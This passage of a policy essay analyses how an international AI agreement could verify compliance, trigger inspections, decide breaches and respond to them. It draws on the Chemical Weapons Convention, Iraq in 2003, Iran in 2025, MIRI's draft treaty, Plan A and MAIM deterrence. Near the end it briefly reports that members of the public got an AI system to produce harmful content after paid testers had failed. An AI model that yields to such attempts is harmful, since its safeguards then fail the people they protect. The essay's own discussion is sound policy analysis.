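| One | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% | 0.5 |
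| Two | 9.0 | 2.5 | 78% | 1.0 |
| Three | 8.6 | 0.1 | 99% | 1.4 |

An honest country with 100 data centres would have a 99 percent chance of at least one flag in each round of testing. If one flag counted as a breach, every large country would seem to be in breach almost all the time, and a hostile government could choose when to act on the apparent breach.

A second test helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose half of the honest sites that fail the first test do so because of unusual but legal work that also makes them fail the second. About 26 honest sites and 9 cheats then fail both tests, so a site that fails both has only about a 26 percent chance of being guilty. Power readings and network traffic could easily share a cause of error like this. Re-running samples of the recorded work would be a better way to follow up odd traffic.

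Intelligence sources can have the same problem. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that four sources had described Iraq's mobile laboratories for biological weapons, which sounded like strong confirmation. The laboratories did not exist. The main source was a defector who later admitted that he had lied, and American military intelligence had labelled another source a fabricator before the speech.

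The strength of the evidence from a failed test also depends on why the accuser suspected the site. If whistleblowers name certain sites and one in five of their tips is right, a single failed test makes a violation 83 percent likely. A government that scanned 1,000 sites and presents the worst result has much weaker evidence. Accusers should therefore have to disclose why they tested a site and how many others they tested.

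An AI agreement could base its rules of evidence on this arithmetic. The parties would measure each test's error rates in joint trials before relying on it. A state flagged by one test would have to explain itself, and a second flag from a different method would trigger an inspection. Only what the inspectors found could support a finding of breach. A 78 percent chance of guilt is enough to justify an inspection, but a government that bombed every site at that level would hit an honest one more than a fifth of the time.

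Someone who thinks a single hidden training run could cause human extinction may want to act on a 16 percent chance. This is a good reason to send inspectors quickly and have the operator pause the chips while they look. An honest operator would lose a few days of work.

### Who can start an inspection

Existing treaties differ in what they require of an accuser. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless the convention's Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Stopping it requires three quarters of all Council members (31 of 41), and the Council can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

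Under the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the council's 51 members vote for it, and the council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. An abstention therefore helps the accused state. Under the chemical convention it helps the accuser, because an inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote against it.

The test ban also requires a request to rest on data from the treaty's own monitoring stations, on technical information a state has lawfully gathered, such as by satellite, or on both, so a spy's report is not enough. The accused state gets up to 72 hours to explain itself. If an inspection goes ahead, the inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of its approval, and a majority of the council can then end it.

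Both treaties allow penalties for states that abuse their right to request inspections. After a challenge inspection, the chemical convention's council reviews whether the inspected state broke the rules and whether the request was abusive. If the request was abusive, the council considers whether the accuser should pay some of the costs. The test ban goes further by letting its council charge the accuser for preparing the inspection, suspend its right to request inspections and bar it from the council for a time.

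Having to pay for an abusive inspection request would hardly deter a government bent on war, although a ruling that it had abused the treaty might lose it some allies. Nobody knows how well either treaty screens out such requests, since no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force.

For AI, the chemical convention's approach seems better for starting an inspection, because an operator could destroy evidence while dozens of delegations consulted their capitals. Declaring a breach should be much harder than starting an inspection. The convention also separates the two steps by having inspectors report the facts and how far the state cooperated, while the council decides whether the state broke the rules.

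States can ignore an agreement's procedures for investigating violations. On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites, a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead. Russia could not have vetoed an inspection, although it could veto a Security Council resolution. Inspectors had visited one of the three targets, a research centre at Barzah, in November 2017 and seen no violations of the convention.

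In 2023 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out the Douma attack. The three governments were therefore probably right about who was responsible, but the finding did not show that Barzah was still making chemical weapons. An inspection might have shown whether it was, although Syria had hidden parts of its programme from inspectors before.

### How Resolution 1441 became a case for war

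By the autumn of 2002, British ministers had discussed an inspection ultimatum as a way to help justify an invasion of Iraq. The first American-British draft of a Security Council resolution, which leaked in early October, would have authorized member states in advance to use "all necessary means", the Council's usual phrase for force, if Iraq failed to comply at any point. It would also have let permanent members of the Council place their own people on the inspection teams, and let UN or national troops enforce no-fly and no-drive zones.

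After France and Russia objected, negotiators removed all three provisions and added that any further breach would go to the Council "for assessment". The final text still declared Iraq in "material breach" of earlier resolutions, gave it a last opportunity to comply and warned of "serious consequences". The Council adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November by 15 votes to none.

The American ambassador, John Negroponte, assured the Council that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity", meaning that a breach by Iraq would not by itself authorise force. If the inspectors or any member state reported a breach, the matter would return to the Council "for discussions" (statement reproduced by Global Policy Forum). But he also said that if the Council failed to act decisively, the resolution would not stop any state from defending itself against Iraq (UN News, 2002), and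 he reserved a right to enforce the Council's resolutions (United Nations meeting summary).

Britain gave the same assurance that the resolution did not automatically authorize force, and France, Russia and China said so in a joint statement. But the resolution did not settle who would decide whether Iraq had committed a breach serious enough for war if the Council discussed the matter and could not agree.

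On 19 December Powell announced that omissions in Iraq's weapons declaration were a further material breach. The inspectors never made such a finding. In March 2003 their head, Hans Blix, reported that Iraq was cooperating more and that the remaining work would take months. Powell told the Council that the limited progress had come only because of a large military force. According to a United Nations account, Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, replied that real disarmament was under way and that no new resolution was needed. The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a second resolution declaring that Iraq had missed its last chance, but they lacked the votes and abandoned the attempt on 17 March.

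The British attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, published his legal case the same day. In 1990 the Council had authorised "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the region. Goldsmith argued that the 1991 ceasefire had only suspended this authority and that a material breach revived it. The preamble of *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441* (UN Security Council, 2002) cites the 1990 authorisation. In his view, the new resolution required the Council to discuss a further breach but not to make a further decision.

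Goldsmith's argument still required someone to determine that Iraq had committed a breach. His office asked Downing Street to confirm that this was Tony Blair's view, and Downing Street replied the next day that it was. The Chilcot inquiry later found it unclear what Blair had based this view on. The United States cited the same resolutions when it invaded, and afterwards its searchers found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

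Negroponte's assurance was narrowly accurate, since the Council did discuss Iraq again. An AI agreement would need to do more than rule out an automatic right to use force. It should specify which body determines a breach and by what vote, and bar parties from treating a breach as established without that vote. A government could still ignore the clause, but it could not claim to be acting under the agreement, as Britain and the United States claimed to be acting under the Council's resolutions.

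### The finding on Iran in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) voted that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement, which lets the agency check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Nineteen of its 35 members voted in favour, three (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) against, and 11 abstained. It was the board's first such finding against Iran in almost 20 years.

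The finding mainly concerned an old dispute. Since 2019 Iran had failed to credibly explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Most of the suspected work there dated from before 2004. Two weeks earlier, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had reported that he had no credible indications of a current secret programme of that kind, but that he was seriously concerned about Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium. The board also expressed support for the talks between Iran and the United States.

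Israel attacked Iran early on 13 June. Iran accused the IAEA of giving Israel a pretext, and the Iranian foreign ministry spokesman told Grossi that he had made the agency a partner in a war of aggression. Grossi replied that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a bomb. He said the agency's reports could hardly serve as a basis for military action, which was a political decision made by others.

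The vote probably did not cause the attack. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and had first planned to strike in April. Israel's central claim was that Iran was close to a bomb, and the board had made no such finding. Still, the timing made Iran's charge plausible to anyone who heard on Thursday that Iran was violating its nuclear obligations and on Friday that Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

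An inspection body would lose its purpose if it held back accurate findings whenever someone might misuse them. But it can make misuse harder by stating in the finding itself what the inspectors did not find. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi made his clearest statements on this in interviews several days after the bombing of Iran began. By early July, Iran had suspended cooperation and the inspectors had left, so the agency could no longer check Iran's highly enriched uranium.

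### Snapback

A second procedure, aimed at Iran, also relied on an automatic response, but with sanctions instead of force. When the Security Council endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in 2015, it lifted its sanctions but provided a way to restore them, known as snapback. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of conduct that it "believes" to be significant non-performance. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A participant that was also a permanent member could veto that vote, so it could bring the sanctions back alone, without having to prove its accusation.

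The first Trump administration tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after withdrawing from the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members objected, most of them because the United States was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action.

Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision by six months also got four votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise them, arguing that the three European governments had broken their own commitments and skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes.

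There was little doubt that Iran had gone far beyond the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal, although it began doing so only after the United States left. The governments disagreed mainly about who was still entitled to declare a breach. The deal's snapback mechanism prevented a veto from blocking the return of UN sanctions, but it could not make Russia and China apply them. An AI agreement with a similar trigger should at least specify whether a party that has stopped complying can still use it.

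### Who would rule on an ambiguous training run?

Suppose a company in Shenzhen gets permission under the MIRI draft for 20 training runs of 8 × 10²² operations each. It tries different settings in each run and keeps the best model. Each run is far below the limit of 10²⁴ operations, but together they use 1.6 × 10²⁴. The draft defines a training run to include a "large-scale" search over settings, but doesn't specify how large that is. American officials could call the whole project one banned run, and Chinese officials could reply that American inspectors had approved all 20 runs in writing.

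Under Article XI of the draft, Washington would notify Beijing of its concern. Beijing would have to acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. If Washington were not satisfied, it could take the case to the Executive Council, which could ask for more documents, hold closed technical sessions or order an inspection.

MIRI's summary describes this council as a possible "neutral arbitrator", but the council needs both American and Chinese consent, so it could not find either country in breach without that country's own vote. The two governments could find Brazil in breach without its consent, because Brazil has no vote.

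A deadlock would protect an innocent state from a false finding, but not necessarily from attack. Under Article XII, a party may take protective actions if there is "credible evidence" that another state is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the rules. No clause specifies who judges the evidence, so in practice the government that wants to act would judge it. The council would review the action only afterwards, and the United States or China could block a ruling against itself.

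Article XII forbids using protective actions as a pretext for regime change or for taking territory. But because nobody else judges the evidence beforehand, a government could honour those limits and still destroy a data centre over a dispute about definitions. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines in the hope that governments will wait for a ruling. They point out that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security, but an agreement doesn't have to authorise such action in advance. The draft could require a finding first, at least where the only evidence is a disputed count of operations.

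The technical body would also have to pass everything it receives to both governments unfiltered. Each could then build its own case from the same raw data and publish only the parts that helped it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI's earlier version, had a better safeguard against this. Its agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation, and would then give all parties enough information to judge the case themselves.

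The earlier version also avoided deadlock, because a majority of its 15-member council could rule that a state had broken the agreement. But it did not bar the accuser or the accused from voting, and it seems very unlikely that the United States or China would accept a verdict from eight other governments.

Votes could instead depend on each state's contribution, as they did in Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that allocated votes by investment. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* uses Intelsat as its main model for a joint project to build advanced AI, but the same rule would work badly for judging breaches. If votes were allocated in proportion to chips, and the United States had 10 million of the world's 15 million, as in the invented figures used earlier, it would win every majority vote.

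### Plan A's missing procedure

Plan A leaves disagreements to the American and Chinese leaders. In its scenario for 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it, and so could pick up new abilities after its safety tests. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The US president telephones Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, Plan A expects governments to ban whatever a majority of countries, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe.

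The review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is only half an agreement. The plan describes in detail how governments would monitor chips, and how each side could destroy the other's chips if it accepted losing its own, but says almost nothing about how they would settle a dispute before it came to that. The review argues that an agreement should narrow what the parties still have to fight over, and that governments will hesitate to expose their economies to a rival without rules for settling disputes. It suggests that the plan could regularly produce standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

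The AI Futures Project replied that its members had debated how much structure to impose and thought they had made the right choice. It offered to adopt a better procedure if anyone could suggest one. It argued that, even without one, open research and the threat of mutual destruction would be a significant improvement on the present, when governments know far less about each other's AI.

The reviewer answered that in nuclear deterrence, radar can show that a missile is in the air, but to learn that an AI project has become dangerous, governments might have to wait for a consensus among experts who notoriously disagree. Each government would therefore suspect that the other might destroy its chips for some unrelated reason. For example, China might destroy America's chips if its own economy depended less on AI chips than America's did.

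This is the stronger side of the argument, because more openness will also reveal more ambiguous cases to dispute. But the reviewer also has no procedure to offer, and suspects that China would reject any rule the United States accepted. The review cites the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system as a working procedure, but that system has lacked a functioning appeals body since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. The MIRI draft has formal rules, but if the United States and China disagreed, the decision would also come down to bargaining between their leaders.

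| Procedure | Who decides | If they can't agree |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical challenge inspection | Council of 41 | The inspection goes ahead |
| Test ban inspection | Council of 51 | No inspection |
| Resolution 1441 | Unclear | States drew their own conclusions |
| Iran snapback | Any participant can trigger it | Sanctions return |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | The United States and China | No finding, but a party may act on "credible evidence" |
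| MIRI's earlier version | Majority of 15 | Majority prevails, and a party may still act on "credible evidence" |
| Plan A | Leaders, by bargaining | Threats, up to destroying each other's chips |

The American and Chinese governments might accept an outside report on the facts more easily than a binding verdict. A panel could include equal numbers of American and Chinese experts, plus others from countries that both governments trust. It would report what the chips had been used for, how often its tests give wrong results and where its members disagreed. Neither government would have to accept the panel's conclusions, but the report would make it harder for an accuser to exaggerate or for a government that had cheated to deny everything.

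The operator would pause the disputed work and preserve its records until the panel reported, without admitting fault. The pause matters more for larger runs. At the speed assumed earlier, 2,000 H100 chips would perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations in the five days that the MIRI draft allows for an explanation, about a third of the draft's limit. With 100,000 chips, the total would be about 17 times the limit.

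In the Shenzhen case, the panel would probably find that both governments had read the definition reasonably. The governments could then agree that any future search over settings counts as one run, and decide what to do with the existing model without accusing the company or its government of cheating.

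## What may be done about a breach, a refusal to join or a withdrawal

Suppose three states each run 1,000 H100 chips that no inspector has seen. The first joined the agreement and hid the chips, the second never joined, and the third joined, gave proper notice and left. The chips are equally dangerous in all three states, but only the first state has broken a promise. An agreement that lets governments respond to all three in the same way makes refusing or leaving an offence, and MIRI's draft comes close to doing this.

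### Protective actions

When the draft's Executive Council finds that a member has broken the rules, it may order more monitoring, make the member give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend protective actions. Under Article XII, protective actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. Governments should normally try trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but they may skip these steps in an emergency. A government that takes protective action must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop.

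Under Article I, members must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" by other members to prevent superintelligence in states that refuse to join. MIRI reads this as not requiring members to enforce the ban on outsiders. The duty is still considerable, because the draft doesn't define "reasonable". If American aircraft were flying to bomb a data centre in a non-member state, a neighbouring member that closed its airspace to them might be in breach.

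A member may withdraw under Article XV if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give 12 months' notice and use that time to remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Even then, other members may take protective actions against it under Article XII if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. According to Article XV, cooperation during the notice period helps everyone avoid such actions, and a departing government could easily read this statement as a threat.

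Article XII covers attempts by both members and non-members to build superintelligence "in violation of" the agreement, so its wording treats non-members as if they had signed it.

Members also promise not to treat a measured protective action as a provocation or retaliate for it. As worded, this covers strikes on a member's own territory. For example, China would be promising not to respond if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre based on evidence that only Washington had judged. Neither government seems likely to sign such a promise or keep it.

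### Why the draft names force openly

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the possibility of force unstated. They state it because they think the agreement depends on deterrence, including of leaders who believe superintelligence would benefit them. They also argue that governments which understood the danger would probably attack a rogue project anyway, so it is better to have rules on when and how they may do so. Only a text that explicitly mentions force can require a public statement, limit the targets and forbid regime change.

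These limits are worth having, but their legal basis is weak. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence and on the claim that the speed of AI threats may justify acting early. But a training run is not an armed attack, and no treaty can override the UN Charter. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel said would be used to make bombs. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter. Governments that believed in a real risk of extinction might judge a strike on a data centre differently, but that would change the law as most states understand it.

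The draft's precedents show mainly that such attacks happen. They include Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in about 2010, and the bombings of Iraq in 1998 and Iran in June 2025. Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718 as a precedent for action against a state that has withdrawn. In that resolution, the Security Council collectively imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, but did not authorise force. It is a better precedent for referring a case to the Council than for letting one member attack.

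A state can invite foreign troops in, but lawyers disagree about whether joining a treaty can count as permanent, advance consent to protective actions. Cyprus shows the practical risk of such consent. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved a right to act alone, with the "sole aim" of restoring the island's constitutional order. After a coup backed by the Greek military government in July 1974, Turkey cited the treaty and invaded. The coup leaders fell within days, but Turkey launched a second offensive in August, and its troops still hold about a third of the island.

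The treaty limited the purpose of any intervention about as clearly as Article XII does, but the limit did not restrain the troops once they had landed. MIRI could keep the article's restrictions on protective actions and drop its permission for them. MIRI's summary describes Article XII as acknowledging a right that states already have, but the article "authorizes" protective actions. A revised clause could specify that the agreement authorises no force, and that any member which uses force must still publish its evidence, spare civilians and take no territory.

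### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of attack could restrain AI development without a treaty. As IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* recounts the argument, great powers would fear for their survival if a rival were about to build superintelligence alone. A threatened state would therefore attack the rival's data centres with malicious code or, if necessary, with missiles aimed at the chips and their power supply. If each state knows this, none will try to race ahead. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

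MAIM's proponents think it describes the world as it already is, and that governments could make this situation safer. The powers would explain in advance how they would escalate, from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical strikes, and would build large data centres away from cities. *5 Plan A scenarios* notes the attraction of simply agreeing that each side may act when the other seems to be moving towards superintelligence, since this avoids upending how modern civilisation works.

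It is hard to know when a rival would strike to stop a superintelligence project, because no radar can show how close the project is. Suppose China would strike once it believed that an American company was within a year of superintelligence. If Washington thinks the company is three years away, it will see no reason to hold back, and the strike will come as a surprise. Covert sabotage doesn't make the threshold for a strike any clearer, because engineers whose training run keeps failing may blame a software fault and never realise that another government is warning them.

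A second objection is that attackers can destroy only what they can find. Imagine that a strike destroys 90 percent of a country's chips during preparations for a six-month training run. The run would then take 60 months on the remaining chips. But if better algorithms keep cutting the number of operations needed by a factor of three each year, the developer could wait two years and need only

*60 / 3² ≈ 7 months.*

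It would finish after about 31 months, so the attack would have delayed it by roughly two years. Destroying chip factories as well would lengthen the delay, while hidden or underground data centres would shorten it. A state that expected such attacks would have good reason to build such centres. After the attack on its Osirak reactor, Iraq moved its nuclear effort into a larger, secret programme.

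Escalation is the most serious danger. If Chinese leaders thought that American superintelligence would end their power for good, they might not stop at cyberattacks. After a physical attack on their largest data centres, American leaders would have to guess what was coming next. In nuclear deterrence, each side can wait because it expects to be able to retaliate after being hit. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may face a rival it can no longer hurt, so it is under pressure to strike early, when its evidence is weakest.

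MAIM's supporters are probably right that some governments would consider sabotage whatever the terms of a treaty. That is a reason to give them quicker ways to find out what a rival is doing. The treaty still shouldn't permit sabotage, because that would excuse an attack on mere suspicion.

### Data centres as hostages

Plan A uses a related threat for a different purpose, to stop either side from profiting if the deal collapses. A comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, apparently by one of the plan's authors, estimates a chance of around 10 percent that a secret project reaches AI at the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The authors give the deal itself a roughly even chance of collapsing, so planning for a collapse deserves at least as much attention as the inspections.

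If Plan A collapsed, the data centres that the parties had built in the meantime could speed up the AI race. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares them to fuel waiting for a fire. Someone who already puts the chance of extinction at 99 percent would lose little from a faster race. But someone who puts it at 10 percent, because a shortage of chips would keep progress slow without Plan A, could find that the plan had made things much worse.

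The AI Futures Project would respond with "mutually assured compute destruction". In its scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so that each could quickly seize the other's chips. The host countries receive money, jobs and a share of the new AI economy. If the deal dissolves, American and Canadian forces move on the Chinese sites, and China destroys its chips to keep them out of American hands. The reverse happens in Mongolia. Another version uses remote switches, with each side's chips running only while the other side sends them regular "continue" messages.

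An invented example shows why a government might be tempted to seize the sites first. The United States and China each have 10 units of computing power at home and 100 abroad, with the American units in Mongolia and the Chinese units in Canada. If both destroy everything abroad, each is left with 10. But if American troops seize the Canadian sites before the chips self-destruct, the United States has 110 units to China's 10, even if it loses its own 100 in Mongolia. A government won't risk this if it expects the deal to last, but it has little to lose by trying if it expects the deal to collapse next month anyway.

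The "continue" messages would reduce this temptation, because the victim of a surprise attack could retaliate just by no longer sending them. But a cut cable or a software fault could then shut down much of a country's economy. A government could also stop sending the messages over an unrelated dispute, such as Taiwan, as the reviewer of Plan A feared.

Davidson's first concern is that the parties may be slow to detect a violation. By the time they destroy the chips, a cheating party may already have used them to develop better algorithms or a stronger model, which it can take home.

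Friedman objects that the scenario treats Canada and Mongolia as mere conveniences. Mongolia has about 3.5 million people and borders only China and Russia. The plan works only if Chinese troops could take the American sites there, so it gives China a standing reason to invade. If Mongolia had not consented, an invasion would be an attack on Mongolia, whatever Washington and Beijing had agreed. Switches inside the chips avoid this problem and seem better, although both governments would have to trust that the switches did nothing else.

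### Plan B

If China refused a deal altogether, the United States could try to stop it by force. The AI Futures Project examines this option in *AI 2040* and advises against it. Plan B means fighting China with a US-led coalition, according to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*. In the scenario, the president brings American AI development into one national project, and the coalition attacks Chinese data centres and chip factories, first with malicious code and later with physical strikes. By 2031 analysts nevertheless expect China to reach superintelligence within the year, and the president has to choose between war and handing control to AI systems that may not be safe. The AI Futures Project would reject both and look for a better plan.

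An earlier version was less openly a campaign against China. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's 2025 guest post for the AI Futures Project, described a plan to "burn the lead". The United States would build up a lead of at least a year, sabotage projects that didn't cooperate, and then use up that lead making AI safe. Marsh thinks a deal would cut the risk of a takeover by AI or by a small group of people by roughly half or more.

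His main reason is that nobody knows how such a race would end. The United States could gain a decisive military advantage and impose its will on everyone else. It could hand control to AI systems early to gain that advantage faster. China could anticipate either development and escalate, perhaps to a world war. Or the two countries could still make a deal, but they would have far more chips to find and would trust each other far less. Sabotage would also gain much less time than an agreement. Leaders could use the contest to justify secrecy and keep the strongest models for themselves.

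Preparing for Plan B could still make a deal more likely. The worse China's prospects without an agreement, the more it should be willing to accept, as in Fearon's bargaining model. Marsh takes this argument seriously but worries that measures such as better tools for sabotaging foreign data centres could make racing look more attractive to Washington and would frighten Beijing. If the United States offered a treaty while assembling a coalition to attack whoever refused it, the offer would also look very much like the ultimatums of 1914 and 2003, even if the president sincerely hoped the other side would accept.

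Kokotajlo has suggested a less threatening response to a refusal. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he would have the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. A serious drawback is that Washington could give up some of its lead and get nothing in return. Unlike a bombing, though, a domestic rule could be reversed if China didn't follow.

### Responding in steps

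A safer agreement would take a member that appears to have broken the rules through a series of responses, each of which ends as soon as the member puts things right:

1. **Consultation.** The accused state explains itself within days. Meanwhile the operator pauses the disputed work and keeps its records.
2. **Correction.** If there was a breach, the state gets a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to declare missing chips or seal a forbidden model. An honest mistake has no further consequences.
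3. **Suspended benefits.** The state loses its vote, new chip deliveries and shared computing time.
4. **Sanctions.** Members vote on wider measures, beginning with the companies and agencies responsible.
5. **Referral.** The case goes to the UN Security Council with the full technical report, including any dissenting views.

The text would also need to specify that no step authorises force, and that a state's failure to correct a breach gives no one a right to attack it. Otherwise a correction period could become a "final opportunity" like the one the Security Council gave Iraq in 2002.

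MIRI's draft takes some of its graduated responses to a breach from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members have used theirs at least once. In July 2020 the convention's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind three attacks in 2017. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its rights to vote and hold office. Assad's government changed nothing, presumably because it cared little about those rights. A state that lost a fifth of its chip supply would have more reason to comply.

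The Soviet Union agreed to correct a serious breach without any use of force, but it took six years. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did not allow one. The United States raised it repeatedly in consultations, and in 1988 refused to conclude new treaties on long-range weapons until the radar was gone. In 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle it and admitted the violation.

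Parties to an AI agreement won't have six years, and a trained model is harder to remove than a radar. The operator can delete the file in front of inspectors, but nobody can prove that no copy exists. The pause at the first step therefore matters more than any later step, and it works better with a high training limit. A run on 100,000 H100s would pass a limit of 10²⁴ operations within hours, before any consultation could begin, but would take 29 days to reach a limit of 10²⁶.

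| | MIRI draft | Response in steps |
|---|---|---|
| A member breaks the rules | More monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, protective actions | Correction period, lost benefits, sanctions, referral |
| A state refuses to join | No chips or chipmaking equipment, protective actions if it seems to be building superintelligence | No chips from members, a standing offer of partial membership, no punishment |
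| A member withdraws | 12 months' notice, loss of all large clusters, protective actions still possible | Notice, return of chips received through the agreement, old breaches still count |

Under partial membership, an outsider could, for example, register its large data centres in return for a limited supply of chips. This would offer little protection against a state determined to build superintelligence alone. Other governments would then have to take the case to the Security Council, or argue that an attack was imminent enough to justify acting in self-defence. They would have to make that argument under the MIRI draft as well.

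### Are mild penalties enough?

Critics of a response in steps can reply that a state might gain so much from cheating that suspended votes and lost chip deliveries would look cheap. The arithmetic supports them. As in the earlier calculation for inspections, let *G* be the gain from undetected cheating and *p* the chance of detection. Cheating stops paying once the penalty *P* is large enough:

*P > G × (1 − p) / p.*

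| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if *G* = 20 | Penalty needed if *G* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 1,000 |
| 70% | 8.6 | 429 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 111 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 10 |

Fairly mild penalties are enough if cheating brings a modest commercial advantage, but if it brings lasting dominance over every rival, no trade sanction is likely to be large enough unless detection is almost certain. Threatening war raises the penalty *P* only if the cheat believes the threat, and threats to bomb a nuclear power over a training run are not very believable.

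Better detection works more reliably. With a 99 percent chance of detection, a penalty of only 10 is enough to deter cheating, even for the larger prize. The formula also assumes that a state caught cheating keeps nothing, so governments need to stop a training run before it finishes or, if they can't, get hold of the model. If the state kept the model, the penalty would need to be far harsher.

A talk on MIRI's draft, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, points out that cheating, unlike building a nuclear weapon, may be self-destructive, in which case *G* would be negative. But this danger deters only governments that believe in it, and those governments are the least likely to cheat.

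Mild penalties are a weakness if an agreement has poor monitoring, and authorising force in the text wouldn't fix that. A state that cheats still risks war even if the agreement doesn't authorise force, because other states keep whatever rights of self-defence they have and the cheating government can't be sure how they will use them.

### How North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, after inspectors asked to see two suspected nuclear waste sites. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that only one day of the notice period remained. It blamed its withdrawal on American hostility and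 an IAEA resolution. Many governments still don't accept the withdrawal as valid, and the United States counts North Korea as a violator. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

MIRI's withdrawal clause is meant to prevent another case like North Korea's. Scher and colleagues concede that they found no real precedent for making a departing state give up its equipment, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the reactor complex at Yongbyon but held back, largely because a war could have killed enormous numbers of people in South Korea. MIRI's clause would not have reduced that danger, even if it had authorised the attack.

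The clause also makes joining more dangerous. A government that signs knows that if it later withdraws, it must hand over its large data centres or expect an attack. China or the United States could have to give up equipment worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A narrower rule would be easier to accept. A state that left would return the chips it had received through the agreement. It would also remain answerable for earlier breaches, as is already the general rule for treaties, and it couldn't use withdrawal to escape an open investigation, as North Korea tried to do.

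Members who stayed would then face a country with its own chips and no inspectors. Scher and colleagues mention other ways to handle this, such as switches that let American and Chinese officials shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. These resemble Plan A's "continue" messages and carry the same risks, but they apply equally to both leading states and don't require anyone to send troops.

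### When the limits should end

A state is less likely to withdraw if it can see how the restrictions will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight arms and environmental treaties, or groups of related treaties. They covered expiry dates and withdrawal, but none specified conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled. He then rated seven possible arrangements for relaxing a limit on training for accuracy (whether the condition tracks the real danger) and sovereignty (whether states keep control of their own decisions).

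| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
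| Conditions set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, so progress in safety scores well as a condition for lifting the limits. But it is hard to measure. In a test he describes, paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful content. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but several people did within five days of the developers opening the challenge to the public. A treaty that had accepted the first result would have lifted its limits too early. A condition based on incidents has a different flaw, since anyone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an incident.

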